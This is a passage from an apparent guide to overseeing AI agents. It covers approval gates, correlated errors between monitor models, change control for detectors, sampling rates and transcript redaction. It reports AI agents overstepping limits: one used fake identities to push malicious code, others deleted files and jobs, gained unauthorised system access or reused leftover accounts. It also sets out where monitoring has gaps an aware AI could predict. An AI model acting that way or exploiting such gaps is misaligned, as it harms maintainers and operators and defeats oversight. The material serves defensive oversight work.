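Jing's study measures the effect of such separation most directly. Jing put four roles between an agent and the operating system. A *planner* drafts each action. A *policy gate* allows it, denies it or asks a person, and treats no reply as a refusal. An *executor* checks the approval again and runs the action. An *auditor* reviews the record on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, but does not decide what runs. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 fixed rules, and the gate, the rules and the record are all stored where the agent cannot write.

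The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised dangerous actions, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. Jing ran them against eight versions of the system, adding protections step by step. Four of the versions illustrate most of the findings. The attack figures cover the 117 disguised actions that could have run.

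| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, the only addition in the last step, also caused all the refusals of harmless work. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder but the sandbox did not, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed in the sandbox. A company could probably avoid many of these refusals by setting the same boundaries for both.

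The models that Jing merely instructed to seek approval permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations, but that figure includes cases in which the model asked for approval and nobody answered. Jing counts those as executed, assuming that an agent left alone would grant its own request. If a person answered the requests, the figure would presumably be lower. One of the three models never refused anything, though, and treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation. The models were also inconsistent. With randomness set to zero, five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.

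The record was still incomplete when it was kept out of the agent's reach. Entries were lost when programs wrote at the same time, and this stopped only when Jing made the programs take turns, which made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The software also silently skipped damaged entries when it read the record back, so somebody has to count the damaged entries.

The study is limited by having one author and a small benchmark of 313 cases on a single Windows machine. The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those (7.6%) took effect. The model had also predicted five successes, but none were among the five that occurred, so the similar rates are less reassuring than they look. In one of the real successes, the agent deleted a file outside its workspace and the sandbox did not block it. Jing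 had assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing would also block deleting. Anyone relying on a sandbox to protect transcripts should test deletion separately.

Jing also found four defects in the system, all by running it rather than by reviewing the design. Similarly, Anthropic reports that in its own products the standard isolation tools held, but the parts its engineers built around them failed. Both findings are reasons to use the access controls of an established operating system or cloud provider where they are sufficient.

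Jing left out agents that collude, and so the study cannot tell a company whether one agent may approve another's work.

### Why two agents are not two approvers

Separation of duties needs two parties who could disagree. Two agents may not meet this requirement, because one person or agent may control both. If Marta starts one agent to write a change and another to approve it, she has chosen the instructions for both. The two agents are also under common control if the first one starts the second.

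In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that an agent working on a security exercise had tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and had used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it (*Incident Report*, 2026). The institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes a second account that posed as another human user and endorsed the change. Software that counts accounts would have counted an author and an independent supporter. A student had warned the maintainer about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), and the maintainer refused it.

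The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, nearly all by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and cannot yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In some runs, a faulty task description had led the agent to think there was no permitted solution. The case is good evidence that a current model can take such actions without anyone suggesting them, but these conditions make it a poor guide to how often agents do so. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

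Agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one account does not reliably correspond to one agent. AISI's security team discovered the incident through unusual data leaving the test systems, which was recorded outside the agents' environment.

The shop can fix this by counting people rather than accounts. Every account that can approve should come from the staff directory and belong to an employee somebody has met, and no agent should be able to create an account or use an approver's. These rules also guard against what Ruth did in the previous section, when she invented an employee to get a second signature.

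Even if nobody controls both agents and the shop sets up the second one properly, with its own instructions, the two may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that models often agree even when both are wrong, and more so when they share a developer or an architecture. Two closely related models from Meta gave the same answer in 97% of the cases that both got wrong.

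Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. If the first reviewer misses a share p₁ of the bad cases, the second misses p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss one bad detector change in ten, and both would miss 1% of bad changes if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. With those values, the formula gives joint miss rates of 4.2% and 3.3%, so choosing a second reviewer from another family helps a little. Choosing one from the same family that misses only one bad change in twenty would help more, lowering the joint miss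 rate to 2.9%.

Pairing models from different families made little difference in the measurements. Pairs from one family jointly accepted 9.8% of the false statements, and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal states, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. They tested short factual claims, which are much simpler than transcripts or code, and they expect that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

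How strongly models' errors correlate depends a good deal on the task. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Those models are now old, and forecasting is very different from code review, but the result shows that choosing a second reviewer from a different company does not guarantee a different opinion.

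People share blind spots too, but part of the case for Greta is that Marta's agent can neither start her nor write her instructions. Correlations between reviewers' errors don't measure this. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and adds a human for high-stakes ones. A change to monitoring is high-stakes because it affects every later session. An agent can still review the change first, provided it can block the change and its approval does not count as one of the two signatures.

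### What the monitoring model may do

A language model that reads and flags transcripts also holds a role, and it sees more than most people at the company do. The role table should list it with only two powers, reading the transcripts the software sends it and writing flags.

The monitor needs fairly broad read access. OpenAI gives the model that monitors its internal coding agents everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and reasoning. A monitor given only the two-line summary in Marta's session would have had nothing to flag. But the monitor doesn't need to search the archive, open the customer database or use the internet. The software can deliver one transcript at a time and discard the monitor's working memory in between. Anthropic warns that if malicious instructions reach an agent's lasting memory, they load again each time the agent starts. A monitor that keeps no memory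 between transcripts avoids this.

Writing should stop at flags because the monitor reads the most dangerous text in the company. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in an internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. They added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. A monitor meets such text as part of its job. If a transcript does manage to steer it, a monitor that can only write flags will produce a false flag or miss a real one. One that could also close alerts, edit exemptions or delete records could do lasting damage. (Some companies do let AI tools close alerts, which needs safeguards of its own.)

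A missed flag is still a serious failure, and it leaves no record if the monitor writes only when it finds something. The operator should require a verdict on every transcript, including "nothing found", and use a simple program to check that the number of verdicts matches the number of transcripts. The monitor should not be able to revise its verdicts. Each verdict should also follow a fixed form, with a category, a score and a pointer to the passage, because the program that reads it may also be a language model. Anthropic notes that treating one agent's output as more trustworthy than raw tool results creates a new route for malicious instructions.

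### Whether the newest model should watch itself

Monitoring with the strongest available model often means that a model reads the transcripts of its own copies. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 Thinking, since superseded. One objection in the public discussion that followed was that a scheming model could decide not to report itself, and that monitoring is needed because nobody fully trusts the model.

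The OpenAI author agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to watch for collusion. But the author thought it sensible, on balance, to rely mainly on the most powerful models, partly because most of the misconduct OpenAI saw was agents trying too hard to complete the task or to appear to complete it. The author added that, in practice, several monitors check every transcript, and some of them are older models.

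That is a reasonable answer, and the arithmetic supports it if a flag from any monitor counts. Two monitors together then can never miss more than the better one misses alone, however strongly their errors correlate. Adding an older model adds expense and false alarms but cannot make detection worse. If the filter instead requires both to agree, the older, weaker model can block the newer one's correct flags. Somebody has to check which rule the filter applies.

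Older models are less certain to help against a monitor that stays silent on purpose, because Gorbett and colleagues measured only shared mistakes. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that developers train some small, cheap models on the output of a large one, and that these might inherit its faults. A small version of the newest model is therefore a doubtful choice for an independent monitor.

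Fixed rules are useful alongside models because the two have different weaknesses. Jing observes that wording that sounds like authorisation can sway a model but has no effect on a rule, while a rule can miss a variant that a model would recognise. At the shop, one rule could flag every login to the live customer database by an agent identity. It would have caught Marta's session whichever model was in use, but only if the agent had logged in under its own name.

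## Changing detectors, exempting users and switching monitoring off

Suppose the shop adopts that rule, and every agent login to the live customer database raises a flag. In the first week there are 420 flags, about 400 of them from an agent that has good reason to log in because it prepares the nightly stock report. Ines, who reviews the alerts, asks Femi, who maintains the detectors, to stop the false alarms. Femi has several ways to do this, but all of them could also hide real problems.

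### Six changes that reduce what monitoring catches

Femi could raise a threshold so that only logins that retrieve more than a hundred rows count, which would exclude the login where Marta's agent retrieved forty. She could rewrite the AI monitor's prompt to treat reporting work as routine, or lower its *sampling rate*, the share of sessions it reads. She could add a filter that dismisses these flags before Ines sees them, or exempt the stock agent from the rule. She could also switch off logging on the agent's machine, which would stop the flags because the detector would have nothing to read.

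| Change | Who may propose it | Who must approve it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a threshold | Detection engineer | Change approver | After 90 days, unless someone repeats the tests |
| Rewrite a monitor's prompt or replace its model | Detection engineer | Change approver | After 90 days, unless someone repeats the tests |
| Lower a sampling rate | Detection engineer | Change approver and the manager responsible for the agents | After 30 days |
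| Add a filter | Detection engineer | Change approver | After 90 days, unless someone repeats the tests |
| Exempt a user, a system or a kind of action | Agent team or detection engineer | Change approver and the owner of the data involved | On a named date, at most 30 days away |
| Switch logging off | Detection engineer | Change approver and the head of the organisation | After the hours stated in the request, at most 24 |

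Every change needs a time limit, though the exact length is a matter of judgement. Loosened settings tend to stay loose because people complain when a detector raises too many flags, but not when it misses one. When the period ends, the software should restore the stricter setting automatically. This could flood Ines with alerts at a bad time, so the software should warn Femi two weeks ahead and make the switch during working hours.

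Monitoring can also weaken without anyone editing a setting. A supplier may update the model behind the monitor, or an engineer may rename a log field that a detector relies on. A simple program should therefore count how many transcripts each detector reads and how many it flags, and notify someone when either number drops suddenly.

### Exemptions that hide too much

A sound exemption applies to one agent, one kind of action and one detector. For the stock agent, it might cover read-only logins to the stock tables between one and three in the morning. It stops only the flag, and the software still records the session so that Femi can check it later if the exemption turns out to be a mistake. Some employees will ask for an exemption from recording on privacy grounds, but restricting who may read their transcripts usually addresses that concern.

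Anthropic disclosed a much broader exemption in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. Its models normally run with classifiers, programs that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors test and rate the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but often without screening that could have stopped a malicious applicant.

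The cause was a setting meant for internal use that turned off both blocking and the recording of flags, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". An organisation can have good reasons to turn off blocking for people whose job is to provoke dangerous answers, but those reasons don't justify turning off recording too. A record of the flags might have led someone to ask why so many exchanges were not being blocked.

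Anthropic could investigate because it still had the transcripts. It had one of its models read everything the contractors had typed, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely, and it raised its February assessment of the risk posed by its models from "very low" to "low".

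A second incident in the same report involved an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts that the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these agents, also unmonitored, deleted a large number of other jobs. The damage was the only reason anyone noticed. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

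Whoever left this employee out of the logs may have been thinking only of ordinary chat, or may have done it by oversight. The gap became dangerous when the employee started an agent on a sensitive system. Attaching the logging requirement to the system rather than the user is therefore safer. The shop's customer database could refuse any agent whose session the recorder isn't receiving, whoever started it. The database would apply the same check to sub-agents, so an exemption could not spread to them unnoticed.

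Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. In its 31 August statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Preventing accidents is the right aim, since neither incident seems to have required anyone to act in bad faith. But these controls were unfinished, and according to the August report, monitoring did not yet cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

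### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

The best-documented case of people deliberately limiting what a monitoring system caught comes from banking. US banks must look for signs of money laundering and, when they find them, file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, used a commercial program to pick out accounts for its investigators.

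One part of the program gave every account a monthly risk score. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank had the program produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of one for every account above a chosen score, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). An account with a high score therefore raised no alert if enough other accounts scored higher. The bank also ran 22 rules that searched for particular patterns, and it capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most.

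Another setting, the 90-day rule, stopped these rules from raising a new alert on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days. It applied however suspicious the new activity looked, even if the earlier alert had led to a report to FinCEN. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a limited review of three rules found that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A team monitoring AI agents could easily write the same filter to remove duplicate alerts, and it would then suppress new alerts on agents that had just misbehaved.

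The bank knew from its own tests that it was missing real cases because of the caps. From 2007, investigators reviewed samples of activity just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011, the anti-money-laundering staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps.

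It did so to save on staff. The bank had more than $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators, and one employee noted that the number of alerts they worked was "increasingly based solely on staffing levels". The officer in charge of the programme had told the chief compliance officer in 2009 that the staff were already stretched dangerously thin. In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation that employees had prepared for the chief executive.

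The independent check also failed. The bank's regulator had recommended that someone independent validate the software, but the employee who managed it wrote the validation himself. He had a colleague sign that it made sense, assuring the colleague that he "was not making any representation" that he was validating anything. The manager wrote that hiring outside auditors for a more robust review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars. When new managers arrived in 2012, their predecessors told them that the regulators knew about the caps and had at least tacitly approved them. A written approval with a date and a reason would have let the new managers check that claim.

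The bank later re-examined parts of the period, mostly in six-month blocks. It filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million in suspicious activity, and 1,528 of them traced back to the suppressed alerts. In February 2018, FinCEN assessed a $185 million penalty, part of a combined $613 million from several authorities, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2020). The Justice Department also asked the court to make the bank meet with FinCEN every year for two years to explain why its staffing was sufficient and what independent testing it had done.

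In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at the bank, $450,000, its first penalty against a bank compliance officer for not preventing such failures. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him they thought the caps made the system inadequate, and the regulator had warned the bank about the caps several times.

Thirty people can read only a limited number of alerts, and if they have to choose, it is sensible to start with the highest scores. But the bank could have left the remaining alerts in a visible backlog, and its growth would have been a reason to hire more people. Instead, the caps prevented those alerts from being generated, and once the testing stopped, nobody measured what was being missed. Any team that reviews agents will be tempted to set similar caps when its budget is fixed and the number of agents grows.

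### Sampling what a change hides

U.S. Bank's test is easy to copy. Before Femi's filter goes live, the software can list the flags the filter would have suppressed, and someone can read a random sample of them. A larger sample gives stronger evidence.

Suppose a share p of the suppressed flags are real problems. A flag picked at random is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and n flags picked at random are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one real problem is therefore

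1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the suppressed flags are real, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one real flag, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are real, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p when the reader finds nothing in a sample. The usual limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. For a sample of 300 flags, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation. The table applies this method to a filter that suppresses 10,000 flags a week.

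| Flags read, none of them real | 95% upper limit on the share that are real | Real problems that could still be hidden each week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

So a clean sample of 300 still allows for about 100 missed problems every week. That may be acceptable if the problems are untidy code changes, which do little harm, but not if they are agents copying customer data. The figure of 100 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number may well be zero. If the reader finds one real problem in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

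Detecting a bad filter takes far fewer reviews than confirming a good one. In 2014, a consultant examined 68 accounts that U.S. Bank's rules had flagged but that fell below the alert limits, and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. At that rate, reading five such accounts would have given a 91% chance of finding at least one with unexplained activity. Femi can therefore start with twenty flags and go on to 300 only if the twenty are clean.

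The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reader recognises every problem in it. If the reader overlooks one real problem in five, the upper limit for a sample of 300 with no problems found rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The bank's own tests instead sampled activity from just below the thresholds, where real cases are most likely. This is a good way to find out whether a threshold is too high, but a 50% hit rate just below it doesn't mean that half of all activity below it was suspicious.

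Anthropic's check of its contractor traffic was weak for transcripts from deliberate safety tests. Staff read only 30 of the nearly 380 in that group, though they read all 62 of the transcripts that had no obvious explanation. By the formula, a clean sample of 30 cannot rule out a problem in up to about 9% of the group, or roughly 35 transcripts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person before April 2026, for instance as a tester of the safeguards. Such a person's transcripts would have been in the group that staff only sampled. Staff could have read the rest of that group in a few days.

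Reading 300 flags at two minutes each takes ten hours, which is a lot for a small organization. It can instead read 25 a week for twelve weeks, and the result means the same as long as neither the filter nor the agents' work changes much in that time.

### Lowering the sampling rate

A lower sampling rate leaves no list of suppressed flags to check, because the monitor never reads the sessions it skips. Anthropic disclosed its sampling rates in August. Two Claude models read internal traffic after the fact, one looking only at what the agent wrote and the other also reading the prompts. The rates in the table come from extracts quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The last column applies the same formula, with the sampling rate in place of p.

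| Internal traffic | Share the monitor reads | Times something must happen for a 95% chance that the monitor reads one instance |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | All | 1 |
| Tool calls that might have a large effect, from the most common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
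| All traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | About 15,000 |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags, and about half of the text from agent software reaches it at some point, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has focused on where agents are most able to do damage, which makes sense because having a large model read everything is expensive. The low rates can still reveal habits that agents repeat thousands of times a week, but they are almost useless for catching something that happens once.

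Important events can be rare. Prompted by a disclosure from OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. US Representative Casar (2026) cites the number of runs in a follow-up letter asking whether these three incidents are the only ones. A monitor that read a random 0.2% of the runs, or about 282, would have had a 0.6% chance of seeing any of the three incidents (if each was a single run).

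The rates also depend on which software people use, and that can change without anyone's approval. If a team at Anthropic moved from a common coding agent to an obscure one, the second monitor could go from reading 25% of the team's high-impact actions to reading 0.2%. A safer default is to treat unfamiliar agent software as high-risk and read all of its traffic until someone approves a lower rate.

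thezvi objects to leaving any kind of activity entirely unmonitored. Anthropic skips steps in which the agent calls no tools, excludes some non-coding use, and concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps. thezvi would give every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of review. This is sound advice, and it costs little. At 0.02%, though, random review mostly denies agents a place they can count on as safe, and a company shouldn't expect it to catch a particular incident.

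On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It gave no new percentages, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lowest rates have gone up. It also admitted that its earlier work had not covered evaluations, for which it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has built a real-time classifier for evaluations that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access.

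For the shop, the simplest policy is to set rates by what a session can reach. The monitor could read every session that touches the customer database and 5% of the others. If the bill is too high, Femi can propose 2% for the others, and she should state the effect in her request. For something that happens ten times a week, the chance that the monitor reads at least one instance would fall from 40% to 18%.

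### The change procedure

Femi's filter for the stock agent illustrates the whole procedure. She first writes down the problem, the exact change, the date the change expires and what it might hide. She has to describe the problem in a way that someone else can check, such as "The stock agent logs in about 400 times a week to read stock levels." "Too many false alarms" isn't enough, because it would justify any filter.

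Next, the software replays the new version on past transcripts and compares its flags with those of the old version. Over the last four weeks, the rule would have raised 1,680 flags, of which 1,600 came from the stock agent. Femi's first draft dismisses all 1,600. The comparison shows that in 40 of the flagged sessions the agent had opened the customer table as well as the stock tables, which nobody had expected. She narrows the filter to the stock tables, so those 40 flags go to Ines. The narrower filter still reduces the weekly total from 420 to 30.

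A replay can only test for misconduct that has already happened, so the new version must also flag a set of planted cases, which are invented transcripts with known problems. Femi should run the whole set, not just the database cases, especially after rewriting a prompt, because telling a language model to be lenient about reporting work may make it lenient about other things too. She should also run each case several times, because a model's judgment of the same transcript can vary between runs.

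Filters applied after a detector need the same test. thezvi reports that the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. Reviewers would see only the drop in false alarms, while planted cases run through every stage reveal both effects.

Before she decides, Greta draws the random sample of suppressed flags herself, since Femi might be tempted to choose easy ones, and reads them before she reads Femi's argument. Her signature should mean that she looked at what the filter hides, whereas the second employee at U.S. Bank only confirmed that the first one's document made sense.

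No one who gains from a shorter alert queue should approve a change that shortens it, including anyone with a target for alerts closed or a budget for reviewers. Under the role table, the change approver may also review alerts. If Greta does both, the shop should either not give her a target for alerts closed or have someone else approve changes that would reduce her workload.

After approval, the new filter takes effect in stages. For the first week, it only marks the flags it would dismiss, and Ines still receives them, so the shop loses no protection and she may notice something that the replay missed. The filter then applies to a random tenth of sessions and, after another week without problems, to all of them. A shop with little traffic can skip the middle stage, because a tenth of a few dozen sessions is too few to reveal a problem.

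Each stage triggers an automatic notice to the reviewers, the auditor and someone outside the team. The notice gives the exact change, the approver's name, the expiry date and the expected drop in flags. The system that stores the settings should send it, so that sending it doesn't depend on Femi's memory or honesty. If flags were expected to fall by 390 a week but fall by 410, someone should find out what caused the extra drop of 20.

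Finally, the software keeps the previous version ready, and any one person on the team may restore it. Going back to a stricter detector is rarely dangerous, so it doesn't need a second signature. It does need a notice, because a detector that flags everything can hide a real problem among false alarms. After restoring the old version, Femi runs it over every session from the time the faulty filter was live. U.S. Bank had to do the same with years of transactions, while the shop would have a week or two of sessions to go through.

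This process may take Femi a day, plus waiting time. That is a lot for one filter, so she will be tempted to make several small edits and call them maintenance. The shop can keep a fast track for changes that suppress nothing in the replay and miss none of the planted cases, such as correcting a typo or adding a new rule. The software can assign each change to a track, with no way for Femi to override it.

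Reviewers can also weaken monitoring by wrongly dismissing individual flags. In the statement of 31 August, Anthropic said that its automated monitors had flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers had dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer. The company was tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Loosening those criteria reduces what monitoring catches, just as raising a detection threshold does, so changes to the written guidance for reviewers should require the same approval as changes to thresholds.

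### When a faulty detector is halting work

Some detectors block actions as well as flagging them, so a fault in one can stop a business. Suppose a supplier updates the model behind the shop's monitor at two in the morning, and the monitor starts blocking every agent that prints shipping labels. Parcels pile up while Femi is on call and Greta is asleep.

Femi should first check that the detector is wrong. She opens twenty blocked actions at random, which takes a few minutes. If they are all ordinary labels, a fault is by far the most likely explanation, although with a sample of twenty, up to 14% of all the blocks could still be justified. An attacker might also cause a wave of false alarms to get the detector turned off, so she should look at what triggered them and not take an agent's word that the detector is broken.

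The shop can let her act alone if it limits her options in advance. She may turn off blocking by that one detector for that one kind of action, but its flags, its logging and all other detectors must stay on. This requires separate settings for blocking and recording, which Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked. The software notifies Greta and the owner at once, and blocking resumes after four hours unless Greta approves an extension.

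Restoring the previous version of the monitor is better still, if the supplier allows it, because the shop then has a working detector again. If neither option is safe, the shop has to stop the agents. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Late parcels are a nuisance, but a person can print labels by hand until morning. An agent that issues refunds or changes customer records should wait until its detector works.

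In the morning, Femi runs the repaired detector over everything the agents did while blocking was off, and any new flags go to Ines as usual. Greta reads Femi's note and the twenty actions she checked. If the same detector needs the emergency switch twice in a month, Femi should fix it or propose a permanent change through the ordinary procedure, because routinely turning it off at night leaves the shop without its protection during those hours.

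## Deciding who may read transcripts and what is redacted

Greta had to open some of the flagged sessions to judge Femi's filter, and Ines has to open the session behind an alert to judge it. Each transcript contains everything the agent saw, which is usually more than Greta or Ines needs.

### What a transcript exposes

Transcripts are long and can contain sensitive information. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 coding agent sessions from public GitHub repositories. Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls, and more than three quarters of the calls worked with files or the command line. On a company's private systems, the results of such calls can include passwords, customer records and plans for unreleased products. Transcripts also include the user's own messages, which may be personal, such as a request for help wording a sick leave request.

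Transcripts can contain secrets that no one typed. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a session in which a debugging command listed the programs running on a machine, including the full command that had started one of them. That command contained a cloud access key, which then stayed in the transcript for every later step. Scanners that look for a line such as "api_key=" easily miss a key in that position. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that credentials also reach a model through plain-language instructions, which existing secret detectors do not cover. Even a file name can be sensitive, since a reader who sees an agent open "layoff_bob.pdf" can infer that Bob may be laid off.

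Flagged transcripts also reveal how the detectors work. Someone who can compare a month of alerts with the sessions that raised none can infer which behavior the detectors miss.

Reading a transcript can do harm even though it leaves the record unchanged. Anyone who reads a password can use it, and nobody can make a reader forget a customer's address. Copying a transcript also leaves no gap for an auditor to find. A reviewer's account is a good target for a thief because it may give access to passwords from every system an agent has used. Redacting a live password is only a stopgap, since copies may survive in backups, so the organization should replace any password that turns up in a transcript.

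Marta's right to read her own sessions needs a limit too. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent's intermediate messages may contain sensitive data that nobody meant the user to see. If the agent can open a table that Marta cannot, her copy of the transcript should omit the table's contents.

### One transcript in four stages

*Staged disclosure* means that each person sees only what the next decision requires. The detector scans the full text inside a closed system, and only flags and redacted extracts can leave that system. A reviewer sees an extract in which codes replace names and secrets. An investigator sees more, but only after giving a reason tied to a case. In the last step, someone who does not work on the case, who could be the personnel manager at the shop, reveals the employee's identity.

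| Part of Marta's transcript | Detector | Reviewer | Investigator | Personnel manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the agent | Marta | EMPLOYEE-7 | EMPLOYEE-7, an engineer with access to the customer database | Marta |
| Request about the refund emails | Full text | Full text | Full text | – |
| Question about sick leave | Full text | "Private message, 60 words" | "Private message, 60 words" | – |
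| Database password | Full text | PASSWORD-1, read from a configuration file | PASSWORD-1, with a list of other sessions that used it | – |
| Forty customer rows | Full text | "40 rows: name, address, refund amount" | CUSTOMER-1 to CUSTOMER-40, with refund amounts | – |
| Agent's closing summary | Full text | Full text | Full text | – |

Ines can decide whether to open a case without seeing any customer names. Her column shows that the agent found a password nobody had given it, used it on the live database and left this out of its summary.

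The investigator asks to see the rows to check whether the agent took more data than it needed. The codes and refund amounts are enough to show which rows were duplicates. If the investigator concludes that the main fault was a live password in a configuration file, the shop can fix that and close the case without learning who EMPLOYEE-7 is. If the investigator needs to know whether EMPLOYEE-7 had approved the login, the personnel manager can relay the question and the answer.

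The software still needs access to the real names. Without them, it could assign Marta an alert from her own agent, which she might not recognise until she opened it. Each extract should also have an identifier linking it to the original, so that a later reader can check whether the redaction was misleading. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly recommends giving each role a separate view linked to the same source record.

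Ines will often guess who EMPLOYEE-7 is, because the shop is small and only two people work on the refund code. The codes still prevent her from looking up everything a particular colleague has asked an agent. If a case is delicate, the shop can send the extract to a reviewer at another company, who wouldn't know who "an engineer working on refunds" is.

### Deleting, masking, coding and summarising

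*Deletion* is the simplest method and loses the most information. Richards and colleagues mention TraceLab, a dataset of coding-agent sessions from 43 developers. Its makers removed the prompts, tool inputs and ag"ents' output before release. The remaining data can still be useful for studying how heavily people use agents. If Marta's session were redacted this way, it would show that the agent had called a database tool, but not that it had used a password it had found.

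*Masking* replaces each sensitive item with a general label such as [PASSWORD] or [NAME]. The reader can see what kind of item was removed, but not whether two identical labels stand for the same item. If every customer's name becomes [NAME], for example, the reader can't tell whether the agent looked up forty customers or one customer forty times.

Xia and Park measured how much agents depend on such distinctions. Their software sits between an agent and its model's supplier, and hides private values from the supplier. On 200 tasks, four models succeeded 93.5% to 100% of the time with the original text, but only 2.5% of the time when general labels replaced the private values. Labels that also gave each item's type raised this to between 20.5% and 38.5%. With consistent codes that kept the format of file paths and passwords, the models succeeded 89.5% to 100% of the time. These percentages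 don't carry over to human reviewers, who do a different job, but reviewers also have to follow one item through a long record.

*Reversible codes* keep that thread. Xia and Park compute the code for a file path or an email address as

code = HMAC_k(type ‖ value).

HMAC is a standard function that scrambles a text with a secret key k, and the sign ‖ means that the software joins the type ("email") to the value before scrambling. The same value always gives the same code under the same key, and the software can show a short label such as EMPLOYEE-7 instead of the long code. If the function used no key, anyone with the staff list could scramble every name on it and look for a match. Nobody can run HMAC backwards, so an authorised person recovers the name from a table that lists each code beside its value. That table needs stricter protection than any single transcript.

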